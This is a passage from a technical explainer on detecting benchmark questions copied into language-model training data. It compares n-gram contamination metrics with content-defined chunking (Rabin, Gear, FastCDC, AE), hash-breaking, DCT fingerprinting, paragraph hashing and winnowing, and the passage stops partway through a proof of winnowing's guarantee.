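| Share of its tokens inside matching n-grams | 36 |
| The same, with longer matches that may include mismatches | 33 |
| Share of its tokens in the single longest match | 54 |

The longest match was the only metric to find a significant gain on GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, and on MBPP, a programming benchmark. The other metrics add up every match, so a question can score highly because unrelated documents each contain a small piece of it. In mathematics problems, these pieces are often harmless phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of". The longest match counts only one piece, so it understates the copying when a question really is split between documents. On HellaSwag, it did worse than the other metrics at most thresholds.

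Window length also mattered. With 8-grams, 67.9% of the questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, had at least one match in Llama 1's training data, compared with 33.8% with 10-grams. Including the additional questions also raised the estimated gain for the 65-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the longer window had missed real contamination. The researchers found the same for nearly every benchmark and concluded that windows longer than 8 tokens miss too much. They did not test shorter windows, so their results don't show whether decon's default of 5 would be better still.

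The program ranked the questions from least to most contaminated in nearly the same order whether it allowed five replaced tokens or none. The researchers suspect this is because it allowed only replacements, not insertions or deletions.

The best thresholds were low, ranging from about 4% to 40% of a question, and were around 10% for MMLU. In one example, a GSM8K question has "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", while the training data contained "84 cars and 73 motorcycles". The question's contamination score was 0.115, yet the two largest Llama 1 models answered it correctly and the two smaller ones did not. One question is weak evidence, but the researchers thought an accidental match was unlikely.

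With the best settings, the estimated gain for the largest Llama 1 model was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Developers had mostly reported small effects, which the study attributes to metrics that missed leaked questions or included too many false matches.

However, these gains may partly reflect easier questions, because ConTAM compares different questions and those made of common phrases may be easier. The researchers acknowledge that a search over many metrics could favour one that picks out easy questions. At the most lenient settings, metrics also flagged up to about 90% of the questions in GSM8K, MATH or MBPP for the Pythia models, with no significant gain. Those matches may have been false, or the models may have been too weak to benefit from real copies.

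The low thresholds also don't carry over directly to filters that delete documents. A false match only moves a question out of the clean group when a developer sorts benchmark questions after training, but it removes a whole document from a pretraining corpus. A filter with a 10% threshold would delete every page that shares a sentence or so with a long question.

Later evidence on some of these findings is inconclusive. ConTAM found that ignoring n-grams that occur only once in the corpus hides real contamination. A handful of copies barely helped the models in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, but the largest of those models was only about a twentieth the size of the smallest Llama 1 model. An n-gram that occurs once may also belong to a question that the corpus contains several times in slightly different wording.

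*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a test of n-gram matching on known copies. The developers altered questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 13 ways, from stray characters and missing words to paraphrase and translation. They then mixed in unaltered questions from similar benchmarks. With a threshold strict enough to flag none of the unrelated questions, word 8-grams and 13-grams found only about a quarter of these copies, mostly exact ones and ones with light surface edits. That proportion depends on the developers' choice of alterations, so it does not estimate how many copies escape a filter on the real web. Copies were harder to detect for GPQA than for Terminal-Bench, which the developers attribute to GPQA's short questions having less distinctive text to match.

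## How does content-defined chunking decide where to cut a text?

Content-defined chunking slides a short window along a text and cuts wherever the window's hash meets a fixed condition, such as being a multiple of 8,192. Whether it cuts at a given point depends only on the few bytes just before that point, so two copies of a passage get the same cuts wherever they appear, except perhaps near their start. Most working systems also limit how short or long a chunk can be, which can make the cuts differ between copies.

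### The algorithm

The program needs a window length w and a number of bits b (not to be confused with the base of the rolling hash). It then works as follows:

1. It slides a window of w bytes along the text, one byte at a time, and updates the rolling hash at each step. In plain English text, one byte is one character.
2. It cuts just after the window if the lowest b bits of the hash are all zero, which means that the hash is a multiple of 2^b.
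3. It hashes each whole chunk with a stronger function, such as SHA-256, for which collisions are practically impossible.
4. It looks up that hash in a table of chunk hashes from other texts. A match means that both texts contain the entire chunk.

As an example, we can cut "howmanysheepareleft", the end of the farmer question. We use the same three-letter windows and hash as in the "sheep" table and set b = 3, so the program cuts after any window whose hash is a multiple of 8. The first window, "how", has hash 99, so the program doesn't cut there. Of the 17 windows, only "man" (24) and "are" (8) have hashes that are multiples of 8, so the program cuts the text into "howman", "ysheepare" and "left".

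### From plagiarism detection to AI model storage

The idea of cutting text by its content comes from research on copied documents. Brin, Davis and Garcia-Molina (1994), in *Copy Detection Mechanisms for Digital Documents*, proposed hashing each unit of a document, such as a sentence, and ending a chunk whenever the hash left a chosen remainder after division by k. Chunks then contain k units on average. This needs far less storage than keeping every overlapping run of k units, and adding a sentence at the start of a copy doesn't hide the rest. A plagiarist who doesn't know the hash function has to change every unit to be sure of escaping detection.

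Storage researchers later replaced the sentences with a window that slides over bytes. *A Thorough Investigation of Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication* (Gregoriadis, Balduf and colleagues, 2024) traces that version to two studies from the early 2000s. One influential early system was LBFS, a file system for slow networks, described in *A Low-bandwidth Network File System* (Muthitacharoen, Chen and Mazières, 2001). When someone saves a file, LBFS sends only the chunks that the other computer doesn't already have. It uses 48-byte windows and checks the lowest 13 bits of the hash, so chunks average about 8 kilobytes. Together with caching and ordinary compression, this method reduced network traffic more than tenfold on common tasks.

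Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, now uses the technique to divide stored files into chunks of about 64 kibibytes (KiB, units of 1,024 bytes). Its *Xet documentation* notes that new versions of a dataset often change only slightly, and that saved copies of a model can share whole layers. If a user changes a few kilobytes of a 20-gigabyte file, only a few chunks change, according to Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm*. A draft internet specification, IETF's *XET* (2025), describes the same system so that others can build compatible software.

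### How long the chunks are

If hash values spread evenly, each bit is zero half the time, so all of the lowest b bits are zero with probability

$$p = 2^{-b}$$

In the sheep example this is one in eight. (The exact figure is 13 in 101, because the hash has 101 possible values and 13 of them are multiples of 8.)

Now treat each position as an independent trial. A chunk has L bytes if the first L − 1 positions fail and the next one succeeds:

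$$P(L) = (1-p)^{L-1}\,p$$

This is a geometric distribution. To find its mean, μ, note that every chunk uses at least one byte. With probability 1 − p the program does not cut there, and the expected number of further bytes is again μ. So

$$\mu = 1 + (1-p)\mu, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{p} = 2^b$$

Each extra bit doubles the average chunk size. With 13 bits, it is 8,192 bytes.

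Chunk sizes vary widely around that average. About 63% of chunks are shorter than the mean, half are shorter than 0.69 times the mean, and about 2% are more than four times the mean. The standard deviation is almost equal to the mean. Gregoriadis and colleagues found this pattern on random data in their 2026 benchmark, where the Gear hashing rule, with a target of 1,024 bytes, produced chunks with a mean size of 1,024 bytes and a standard deviation of 1,022.

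A long chunk takes up more of the text than a short one, so a random edit is more likely to hit it. On average, the chunk hit is about twice the mean size, so changing one byte in a file whose chunks average 8 kilobytes means storing about 16 kilobytes again.

The trials aren't independent, because neighbouring windows share all but one byte. This makes little difference on random data, but real files contain repeated patterns, and a pattern that produces no cut the first time won't produce one when it repeats.

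### Why the cuts recover after an edit

Suppose someone inserts, deletes or replaces some text, and everything after the edit stays the same. The program decides whether to cut after a byte by looking only at the w bytes that end there. It follows that:

1. Any window that ends at least w bytes after the edit lies entirely in unchanged text.
2. The same window exists in the original, perhaps at a different position, and has the same hash.
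3. The program therefore cuts at that point in both versions or in neither.

The same argument applies to windows that end before the edit. Cuts can appear or disappear only in the edited text and the first w − 1 bytes after it. After the first cut beyond those bytes, every chunk is identical in both versions. In LBFS, an edit can affect cuts in at most the 47 bytes after it, and the next cut comes about 8 kilobytes later on average.

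Here is what happens when we add a word to the front of the sheep question:

| Text | Chunks |
|---|---|
| howmanysheepareleft | howman, ysheepare, left |
| nowhowmanysheepareleft | nowhowman, ysheepare, left |
| sohowmanysheepareleft | soho, wman, ysheepare, left |

Adding "now" makes the first chunk longer and leaves the others unchanged. Adding "so" creates a new cut, because the window "oho" has hash 56, a multiple of 8. That window ends at the second letter of the original text, the last place where a three-letter window can still overlap the inserted word.

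Only "ysheepare" has content-defined cuts at both ends. "Howman" begins at the start of the text and "left" stops at the end of the text, so either chunk might change if the question appeared in the middle of a web page.

### What size limits do to the proof

Without size limits, some files would produce chunks that are far too small or too large. A common case is a long run of zero bytes, where the Karp-Rabin hash is 0 at every position. A program that looks for zero bits would cut after every byte, while LBFS, which checks for a different value, would never cut there. To avoid such chunks, LBFS ignores any match less than 2 kilobytes after the previous cut and forces a cut if a chunk reaches 64 kilobytes. Hugging Face's limits are 8 and 128 KiB.

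With these limits, a cut depends on the position of the previous cut as well as on the window. The previous cut depends on the one before it, and so on back to the start of the file. An edit can therefore affect cuts far beyond the next w bytes.

However, once the two versions share a cut in the unchanged text, all their later cuts agree. From that point, the program reads the same bytes and counts the chunk size from the same place in both versions, so it makes the next cut at the same place too, and likewise every cut after that.

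If the program enforces only a minimum chunk size, the wait for a shared cut is usually short. A candidate is any place where the hash meets the condition. If a candidate comes at least the minimum size after the previous one, the program cuts there in both versions, because its last cut in each was at the previous candidate or earlier. On random data, about 78% of candidates are far enough from the previous one with LBFS's minimum, and about 88% with Hugging Face's.

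But the wait has no upper bound. Suppose the minimum is 2 kilobytes and the candidates are exactly 1.5 kilobytes apart. After each cut, the next candidate comes too soon, so the program cuts at every other one. If it cuts at the odd-numbered candidates in one version and the even-numbered ones in the other, the two versions never share a cut.

A maximum size causes a different problem. In a long stretch without candidates, the program cuts at fixed distances from its last cut. If the last cut differs between the versions, so do all the forced cuts, which is the boundary-shift problem again. It continues at least until the next candidate. The chance that a chunk reaches the maximum on random data is about

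$$e^{-(\text{max} - \text{min})/2^b}$$

For LBFS this is about one chunk in 2,300. For Hugging Face, whose maximum is only twice its target size, it is about 15%.

The size limits restrict how large each chunk affected by an edit can be, but not how many chunks are affected, so Hugging Face's statement that they keep the disruption bounded is only partly right. Muthitacharoen and colleagues warned in 2001 that the limits could stop the chunk boundaries in two versions of a file from lining up again, though they expected this mostly in files with long runs of zeros or repeated sequences. In *Vectorized Sequence-Based Chunking for Data Deduplication*, Udayashankar and Al-Kiswany (2025) agree that one edit could in theory affect many chunks, but report that it affects only a few in real datasets. *The Chonkers Algorithm* (Berger, 2025) presents a newer method that strictly limits both the chunk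 sizes and the effect of an edit.

### Rabin, Gear and FastCDC

LBFS uses Rabin fingerprints, which are closely related to the Karp-Rabin hash. Removing the oldest byte's contribution from the fingerprint at every step is slow when processing terabytes.

Gear removes the old byte automatically. It gives each of the 256 possible byte values a fixed, random-looking 64-bit number, T, and updates the hash by doubling it and adding the new byte's number:

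$$h \leftarrow (2h + T[\text{byte}]) \bmod 2^{64}$$

Every step doubles the contribution of earlier bytes. After 64 steps, a byte's contribution is a multiple of 2⁶⁴, so it disappears from the remainder. Gear therefore has a 64-byte window without subtracting old bytes. The lowest bit of the hash depends only on the newest byte, and the lowest 13 bits depend only on the newest 13 bytes, so Gear programs check the highest bits, which depend on most or all of the window.

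FastCDC (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) adds two techniques to Gear. It skips the start of each chunk, where the minimum size rules out a cut anyway, and it relaxes the condition for a cut once a chunk passes the target size. These changes make chunking faster and chunk sizes more even. However, the same window can now produce a cut in one version of a file and not in another, depending on where the current chunk began.

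Udayashankar and Al-Kiswany measured 2.5 to 3.5 gigabytes per second for FastCDC, just under 1 for plain Gear, and at most 0.22 for Rabin and a variant of it. They attribute FastCDC's speed largely to Gear and the skipping.

### Rules that use local extremes

A program can also choose cuts by comparing byte values directly. Bjørner, Blass and Gurevich's *Content-Dependent Chunking for Differential Compression, The Local Maximum Approach* describes an early version that cuts at a byte larger than all the bytes within a fixed distance on either side. Each cut depends only on nearby bytes, so the cuts line up again after an edit, as they do with a rolling hash. But the program has to go back and recheck bytes it has already read.

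Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2015) avoided this in *AE* with a rule called Asymmetric Extremum. The program looks for a byte that is larger than every earlier byte in the chunk and at least as large as each of the next h bytes. It then cuts at the end of those h bytes.

AE can be applied to letters, with h = 4 and later letters of the alphabet counting as larger. It then cuts our sentence into "howmanyshee", "parelef" and "t". The "y" in "many" is the largest letter in the first chunk, so the cut comes four letters after it. Adding "now" to the front changes the chunks to "nowhowm", "anyshee", "parelef" and "t". The "y" again leads to a cut after "shee", and the remaining chunks are the same in both versions.

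Chunk boundaries can take longer to realign after an edit with AE. It compares a byte with all the bytes since the last cut, so a chunk that starts in a different place may have a different maximum. Zhang and colleagues argue that an edit before the maximum does not change the next chunk, while an edit after it usually changes one more chunk.

RAM, a later variant, finds the largest of a chunk's first h bytes, then cuts after the first byte beyond them that is at least as large. This takes fewer comparisons than AE, but it can fail badly if the rest of the file has only small byte values.

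On random data, both rules produce more even chunk sizes than hashing does. With a target size of 1,024 bytes, the standard deviation in the 2026 benchmark was 209 bytes for AE, 252 for RAM and 1,022 for Gear.

### The 2026 benchmark

Gregoriadis and colleagues compared eight rules without size limits or other additions, which had made earlier comparisons hard to interpret. They tuned each rule on random data and then ran it on four realistic workloads:

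- a month of daily snapshots of the *New York Times* website
- 25 snapshots of a database server
- 33 backups of a server that compiles software
- 207 versions of source code for Linux and three other programs

All four consist of successive versions of the same files, which share much longer passages than a web page that quotes one exam question.

The table gives results for a target mean chunk size of 2 KiB. Speed is measured on random data, in mebibytes (MiB, about a million bytes) per second. The size error is the largest gap between the actual and target mean on any workload. Savings are the share of storage saved on the worst and best workloads, after allowing for 64 bytes of bookkeeping per chunk.

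| Rule | What leads to a cut | Speed (MiB/s) | Largest size error | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE | local maximum | 650 | 12% | 71–89% |
| Gear | rolling hash | 652 | 47% | 66–84% |
| Buzhash | rolling hash | 311 | 69% | 60–85% |
| MII | run of rising bytes | 209 | 84% | 54–81% |
| SeqCDC | run of rising bytes, with skipping | 595 | 82% | 53–83% |
| Rabin | rolling hash | 195 | 95% | 33–85% |
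| PCI | number of 1-bits in the window | 242 | 1,003% | 9–74% |
| RAM | byte matching an earlier maximum | 886 | 5,804% | 1–79% |

AE was the most consistent, and Gear was the best of the hashing rules. RAM was the fastest but saved almost nothing on the source code archives, which contain long stretches of zeros. RAM cannot find a large enough byte in those stretches, so its chunks averaged about 121,000 bytes instead of 2,048.

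Rabin had the opposite problem on the database snapshots, where its average chunk grew only from 95 to 107 bytes as the target rose from 512 to 8,192. Cutting data this finely exposes many duplicates, so Rabin seemed to do best until the researchers counted the bookkeeping, which took up at least 60% as much space as the original data. Runs of zeros may also explain these small chunks, if the program cut at nearly every point where it was allowed to.

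*Accelerating Data Chunking in Deduplication Systems using Vector Instructions* (2025) reports that rules that don't use hashes run two to three times as fast as most rules that do. The benchmark supports this when AE is compared with Rabin and Buzhash, but Gear was as fast as AE.

Cutting at fixed positions ran at 1,820 MiB per second, faster than any of the eight rules, and saved a surprising amount of space. On the database snapshots it even saved more than AE. The source code archives and disk images store data in blocks of regular size, so unchanged data often stays aligned from one version to the next. Fixed positions may not work this well in general. On a similar set of database snapshots, Udayashankar and Al-Kiswany found savings of 37% with fixed 8-kilobyte pieces and 86 to 87% with content-defined chunks.

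The benchmark also revealed an error in how researchers had been setting AE's chunk size. The 2015 paper gave the mean chunk size as (e − 1)h, or about 1.72h, but its derivation overlooked that a byte has only 256 possible values. When h is around 2,000 or more, the next h bytes almost certainly include a 255, the highest value, so only a 255 can qualify as the maximum. On random data, the first 255 appears after 256 bytes on average and the program cuts h bytes later, so the mean is about h + 256.

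For a target of 8,192 bytes, the old formula gives h = 4,768 and chunks of about 5,024 bytes, which is 39% too small. At a target of 512 bytes, the measured error was 13%. Several papers and two public testing tools had used the formula, and one tool, DedupBench, has since corrected it. Because smaller chunks find more duplicates, the error made AE look better than it was in those studies. Gregoriadis and colleagues used corrected settings, so the error does not affect their ranking of AE.

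## Will a copied test question share a whole chunk with the original?

An unchanged copy of a test question is likely to share a whole chunk with the original only if the question is several times longer than the average chunk. With the 8-kilobyte chunks of a storage system, a match is almost impossible. With 64-character chunks, long questions usually match but short ones usually don't. An n-gram filter that checks every position finds unchanged copies of both, as long as the question has at least n words.

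### Why a match needs two cuts inside the question

On a web page, a copied question has other text around it. The chunk containing the start of the question usually begins in the text before it, and the chunk containing the end usually runs into the text after it. Because the program hashes each chunk as a whole, neither will match a chunk of the original. A match normally requires at least two cuts within the question, so that one chunk lies entirely inside it.

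Those cuts must also depend only on the question's own text. If the program uses windows of w characters, any window that ends in the first w − 1 characters of the question includes some of the text before it. A question of L characters therefore has

$$N = L - w + 1$$

usable windows. Suppose each of them leads to a cut with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of no cut is (1 − q)^N. The chance of exactly one is Nq(1 − q)^(N−1), since any of the N windows could be the one. The chance of at least two is what remains:

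$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N - Nq(1-q)^{N-1}$$

With 16-character windows and chunks that average 64 characters, each window has a probability q = 1/64 of producing a cut. A 300-character question has 285 windows and averages about 4.5 cuts, so it has a 94% chance of containing a whole chunk. An 80-character question has 65 windows and averages about one cut, so its chance is 27%.

Many of these matches would mean little, because a chunk can be a few characters long. The table also gives the chance that the question contains a whole chunk of at least 50 characters, the window length in Data Portraits. All the percentages are calculations that assume random hashing and no size limits.

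| Text | Characters | Any whole chunk, 64-character average | Whole chunk of 50 or more characters, same average | Any whole chunk, 8 KiB average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer question | 59 | 15% | 0% | 0.001% |
| Short question | 80 | 27% | 1% | 0.003% |
| Long question | 300 | 94% | 83% | 0.06% |
| Typical paragraph | 435 | 99% | 97% | 0.13% |

Changing the chunk size hardly helps with the 80-character question, because larger chunks mean fewer cuts and smaller ones rarely reach 50 characters. The chance of a chunk of at least 50 characters peaks at about 2%, when chunks average 28 characters. A filter that uses every position would match all 31 of the question's 50-character windows.

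As a rule of thumb, a copied passage must be about 1.7 times as long as the average chunk to have a 50% chance of containing a whole chunk, and about 3.9 times as long for a 90% chance. For 8 KiB chunks, these lengths are roughly 14,000 and 32,000 characters.

Minimum chunk sizes make matches even less likely. LBFS has a 2-kilobyte minimum, so a 300-character question in the middle of a page can't contain a whole chunk, and its chance of a match falls from 0.06% to zero.

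Real benchmark questions are well below these lengths. The first test question in GSM8K, about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, has about 280 characters. One of MMLU's abstract algebra questions, which asks for the degree of a field extension, has about 80. *Hubble* describes the test items it inserted into training data as "usually very short".

Reading passages are longer, but still short compared with a storage system's chunks. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a program that divided scanned books into 1.39 billion paragraphs by subtopic. The median paragraph had 435 characters, and 99% had no more than about 2,450. Even a paragraph of 2,450 characters would have less than a 4% chance of containing a whole chunk if chunks averaged 8 KiB.

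### Cutting after words

Chunks can be much smaller if the program cuts between words. Seo and Croft (2008) tested such a method in *Local Text Reuse Detection*. They call it hash-breaking and trace it to Brin, Davis and Garcia-Molina. The program hashes each word and ends a chunk after any word whose hash is a multiple of p. Chunks should then average p words, and the program stores one hash per chunk.

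Common words can skew this average. Every "the" has the same hash, so the program cuts after all of them or none of them. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of English, so if it causes cuts, a program with a target of 50 words will produce segments of about 15 words. If "of" also causes cuts, every "of the" produces a segment that contains only "the" and matches almost any English document.

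Seo and Croft ignore segments shorter than p words. This removes the worst noise but leaves some of the text without a fingerprint. With p = 3 and random hashing, the rule would discard five in nine segments, which contain about a quarter of the words.

Windows of 16 characters repeat less often than single words, but exam questions have many stock phrases. If a window inside "which of the following is" leads to a cut, the program cuts at that point in every question with the phrase. The formula above gives the average over all possible hash functions, but with any particular one, questions that share wording will tend to match or fail together. In the extreme case of a long row of underscores in a fill-in-the-blank question, all the windows are identical, so either all of them lead to a cut or none do.

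### Hash-breaking against n-grams

Seo and Croft compared hash-breaking with three methods that use overlapping n-grams. The first stores every n-gram hash. The second, "0 mod p", keeps only hashes that are multiples of p. The third, winnowing, keeps the smallest of every w consecutive hashes.

They ran the methods on a collection of news articles and checked the detected pairs by hand. They sorted the pairs into six categories of 100 pairs each, according to how much of each article also appeared in the other. They used half of the pairs to tune the methods and half to test them. The best settings were n-grams of three words, p = 3 for hash-breaking, p = 6 for 0 mod p, and w = 10 for winnowing.

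The F1 scores below combine the share of a method's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column covers pairs in which most of one article appears as a small part of another, the closest case to a test question on a long web page.

| Method | Fingerprints per article | Average F1 | F1 for a text inside a longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3-gram | 316 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
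| 0 mod p | 50 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Winnowing | 56 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Hash-breaking | 44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| DCT fingerprinting | 44 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Hash-breaking kept only segments of at least three words, so any segment that two articles shared also gave them a 3-gram in common. Its better result than 3-grams in the last column therefore doesn't mean that it found copies they missed. The test measured whether each method put pairs in the right category, and accidental 3-gram matches can make the overlap look larger than it is. The test also used only 50 pairs per category, each of which at least one of the methods had already detected.

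The tuned segments were also very short. Under random hashing, the thirteen-word farmer question would have roughly an 80% chance of containing a whole segment of three or more words. That segment might be only "and sells 9", which would be poor evidence of copying.

### A fingerprint that can survive one changed word

In hash-breaking, replacing one word changes the hash of its whole segment, while the n-grams on either side of the word still match. Seo and Croft designed discrete cosine transform (DCT) fingerprinting, the last method in the table, to be less sensitive to such edits.

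The program cuts the text as in hash-breaking and drops the short segments. It then treats the word hashes in each segment as a signal, like the samples in a sound recording:

1. It shifts the hashes so that their median is zero and divides them by the largest value.
2. It converts the resulting values, x₀ to x₍ℓ₋₁₎ for a segment of ℓ words, into coefficients:

$$X_k = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} x_j \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{\ell}\left(j+\frac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

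3. It rounds each coefficient to a few bits and combines them into one fingerprint. If there are too many to fit, it keeps those with low k, which describe the broad shape of the signal.

A change to one word spreads across all the coefficients, and rounding may remove the difference. In one of Seo and Croft's examples, "one woman comedy by person Willy" and "one woman show by person Willy" have the same fingerprint.

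They conclude that the method can tolerate at most one replaced word per segment. Adding or deleting a word changes the number of coefficients, so the fingerprint is likely to change. One replacement can also make the method fail if the new word's hash is a multiple of p, because the program then cuts the segment in two.

In the full collection of 758,224 articles, DCT fingerprinting found reused text in 170,874 and the 3-gram method found it in 171,320. The DCT index took up 239 megabytes, and the 3-gram index took up 1.4 gigabytes. The two methods may have found different articles, and Seo and Croft suspected that some of the DCT matches were false.

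A later comparison, *Detecting the Origin of Text Segments Efficiently* (Abdel-Hamid, Behzadi and colleagues, 2009), was less favourable. Using 8.6 million blog posts and 1.3 million Swiss web pages, the researchers gave each method a fixed amount of memory and tested whether it could identify the earlier document from which each new one had copied most. With 5 gigabytes and the simplest setup, winnowing was right for 98.2% of blog posts, hash-breaking for 96.9% and DCT fingerprinting for 90.0%. Always answering "none" would have scored 62%. DCT fingerprinting did poorly on the Swiss pages at every memory size, and the researchers called its results inconclusive.

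The copied passages in this study averaged 17 words in the blogs and 13 in the Swiss pages, about the length of the farmer question. Hash-breaking still did well, probably because its segments averaged three words and a document could contain several copied passages. The program could miss some passages completely and still find enough matches to identify the main source, but a contamination filter may have only one passage to find.

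Storing every 8-word sequence scored 83.2% here, worse than hash-breaking, because the sequences didn't all fit in memory and the program had to discard some. Memory is less of a problem for decontamination, since an index of benchmark n-grams is small.

Varol, Can and colleagues tested methods for finding Turkish news articles contained in others in *CoDet*. Hashing every substring of length four scored best, with an F1 of 0.85. Their own method, which compares the most distinctive words of each sentence, scored 0.76, but they recommended it for large collections because comparing every substring took too long.

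### Finding similar documents by their chunks

Longer chunks work better when the aim is to compare whole documents. Forman, Eshghi and Chiocchetti (2005), in *Finding similar files in large document repositories*, proposed content-defined chunking for this purpose. Their Hewlett-Packard patent, Forman, Chiocchetti and Eshghi (2010), *Identification of files with similar content*, describes the steps:

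1. The program cuts each file into content-defined chunks and stores the hash and length of each.
2. For each file, it finds all the other files that contain at least one of the same chunks.
3. It adds up the lengths of the shared chunks and divides by the length of the shorter file.

The result is a lower bound on how much of the shorter file also appears in the other. The program reports a pair as similar if the score passes a threshold. This can help someone merging two document collections find revised versions of the same article.

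Dividing by the length of the shorter file lets a small document score highly even inside a much larger one. Some n-gram filters do something similar. The developers of the language model Beam divided the number of matching 13-grams by the number of distinct 13-grams in the test item, and removed a training document if the result was at least 30% (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

An exact copy of a test item scores 100% on Beam's measure if it is long enough to contain a 13-gram. It scores less on the chunk measure because the text before the first cut and after the last cut doesn't count. With 64-character chunks and random hashing, an exact copy of a 300-character question on a web page would score about 54% on average, and an 80-character question only about 9%. The loss at the two ends matters much less when the copied passage is many chunks long.

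### Cutting at line and paragraph ends

Many corpus filters cut text at line or paragraph ends and hash the pieces. This is a simple form of content-defined chunking in which the window is one character long and the program cuts if that character is a line break. As with a rolling hash, adding text earlier in the document doesn't move later cuts relative to the words around them.

People often put a test question on a line of its own. If the text is cut at line breaks, that question becomes a whole chunk, even one as short as "What is the capital of Australia?" But if a web page puts "Q:" before the question or the answer options after it on the same line, the chunk's hash changes and no longer matches the original.

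*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from many sources, uses paragraph hashing to remove any training document that shares a whole paragraph with the evaluation text. It matches paragraphs rather than n-grams partly because n-gram length needs careful tuning. However, it ignores paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens to avoid accidental matches, so it would skip the Australia question. It also skips code, which has many short, repeated lines.

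This removed between 0.002% and 2.753% of documents, depending on the corpus. The Pile had the highest figure, possibly because its creators deliberately included some sources more than once. These figures don't show how many copies the filter missed.

Ardi and Heidemann, in *Precise Detection of Content Reuse in the Web*, applied a similar method to 2.86 billion files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They split pages into paragraphs at HTML tags and looked for identical hashes. They accepted missing altered copies because, at that scale, even a tiny rate of false matches would outnumber the real ones. Exact matching suited their purpose because they found that spammers who republish text rarely disguise it.

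Deduplication programs use lines too. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, counts how often individual lines occur across documents to find boilerplate. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts text at paragraph breaks, line breaks and the ends of sentences. Its program joins any piece shorter than 32 characters to the text that follows, and replaces numbers with placeholders before hashing.

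In the farmer question, "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9." has 34 characters, so it can be its own chunk. "How many sheep are left?" has only 24, so the program joins it to whatever comes next on the page. If the heading "Question 4" appears above the question, the program joins it to the first sentence, and neither sentence matches the original. Without the heading, the first sentence would match, but so would "A farmer has 40 sheep and sells 12."

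A matching sentence is also weak evidence of copying. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from a web corpus and found that about 46% of the remaining text was still in lines that occurred more than once, and 57% was in sentences that did. The most frequent of these were mostly menus, copyright notices and other boilerplate.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses repeated text that crosses a cut or lies inside a longer piece. One fix is to cut at paragraph ends but compare n-grams within each paragraph. The deduplication program in *DataComp-LM* does this with 13-token windows, so an added "Q:" affects only the windows that contain it. The program leaves paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens unchanged.

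Another way is to search for repeated text without first cutting it into chunks. *Olmo 3* did this with suffix arrays, which list every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so that repeated passages end up next to each other. Building a suffix array for a whole pretraining corpus takes a lot of computing resources, so *Olmo 3* split the corpus into 56 parts and processed each separately. As a result, it could not match copies that were in different parts.

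## Which ways of choosing fingerprints guarantee that a copy is found?

Winnowing guarantees a match for every unchanged copy above a certain length, even when it keeps only a small share of each text's hashes. Keeping only the hashes divisible by some number p gives no such guarantee, and neither does ordinary content-defined chunking. Chonkers, a newer chunking method, guarantees a match only for non-repetitive passages dozens of chunks long.

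A method guarantees that a copy is found if, for some length t, any two texts that share an unchanged passage of at least t units also share a fingerprint. The smallest such t is the guarantee threshold. A program that keeps every n-gram hash has a threshold of n. Keeping fewer hashes raises the threshold, and some rules for choosing which hashes to keep have no threshold.

### Keeping hashes divisible by p

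Udi Manber used the 0 mod p rule in 1994 to find similar files, according to Schleimer and colleagues. The rule keeps only the n-gram hashes divisible by p, which is about one in p. The choice depends on the n-gram's text and not on its position, so the same hashes are kept when a copy is shifted.

A copy can be missed if it falls in a gap between kept hashes. With spaces and punctuation removed, "A do run run run, a do run run" has seventeen 5-grams. Schleimer and colleagues give them made-up hashes, the first twelve of which are 77, 72, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98, 8, 88, 67 and 39. The last five are the same as the first five because the text starts to repeat.

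With p = 4, the program keeps 72, 8, 88 and the second 72. None of the six hashes between the first 72 and the 8 is a multiple of 4. Their 5-grams cover the ten characters "orunrunrun", so another document could contain that string and share no fingerprint with this one.

A gap can be any length, so no t is long enough. If hashes are random, a passage with m n-grams has no kept hash with probability

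$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{p}\right)^m$$

which gets smaller as the passage gets longer but never reaches zero. The farmer question has six 8-grams, so with p = 4 the chance is 18%.

If the program misses a question on one web page, it also misses it on all 200, because whether a question contains a kept hash depends only on the question. Fixed grids in both texts would at least find a few of those copies, because the copies start at different positions.

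Content-defined chunking places its cuts with the same kind of test, so it has the same gaps, and a match normally requires two cuts in the copied passage instead of one kept hash. For a passage with 100 n-grams and a rule that picks about one hash in 50, Schleimer and colleagues calculate that 0 mod p would miss the copy 13.5% of the time. Chunking at the same rate would miss it about 41% of the time. A maximum chunk size doesn't fix this, because forced cuts can fall in different places in the two texts.

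One repair that works is to keep a hash whenever it and the w − 1 hashes before it all fail the test, so that every run of w hashes includes a kept one. Even with the best choice of p, the program then keeps about (1 + ln w)/w of the hashes, or 5.6% for w = 100. Winnowing gives the same guarantee while keeping only 2%.

### The winnowing rule

Winnowing keeps the smallest hash in every run of w consecutive n-gram hashes, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. Here w counts hashes, not the characters in a rolling-hash window. Neighbouring runs overlap and often have the same smallest hash, so winnowing keeps far fewer hashes than there are runs.

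With w = 4, the sample text has 14 runs:

| Runs | Hash kept | Its 5-gram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 17 (4th hash) | runru |
| 4 and 5 | 17 (7th hash) | runru |
| 6 to 9 | 8 (9th hash) | nruna |
| 10 to 12 | 39 (12th hash) | nador |
| 13 and 14 | 17 (16th hash) | runru |

A document that shares only "orunrunrun" now matches. Its six shared hashes are 42, 17, 98, 50, 17 and 98, which make three complete runs, and the smallest hash in each is 17.

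The guarantee threshold is

$$t = w + n - 1$$

The proof is short:

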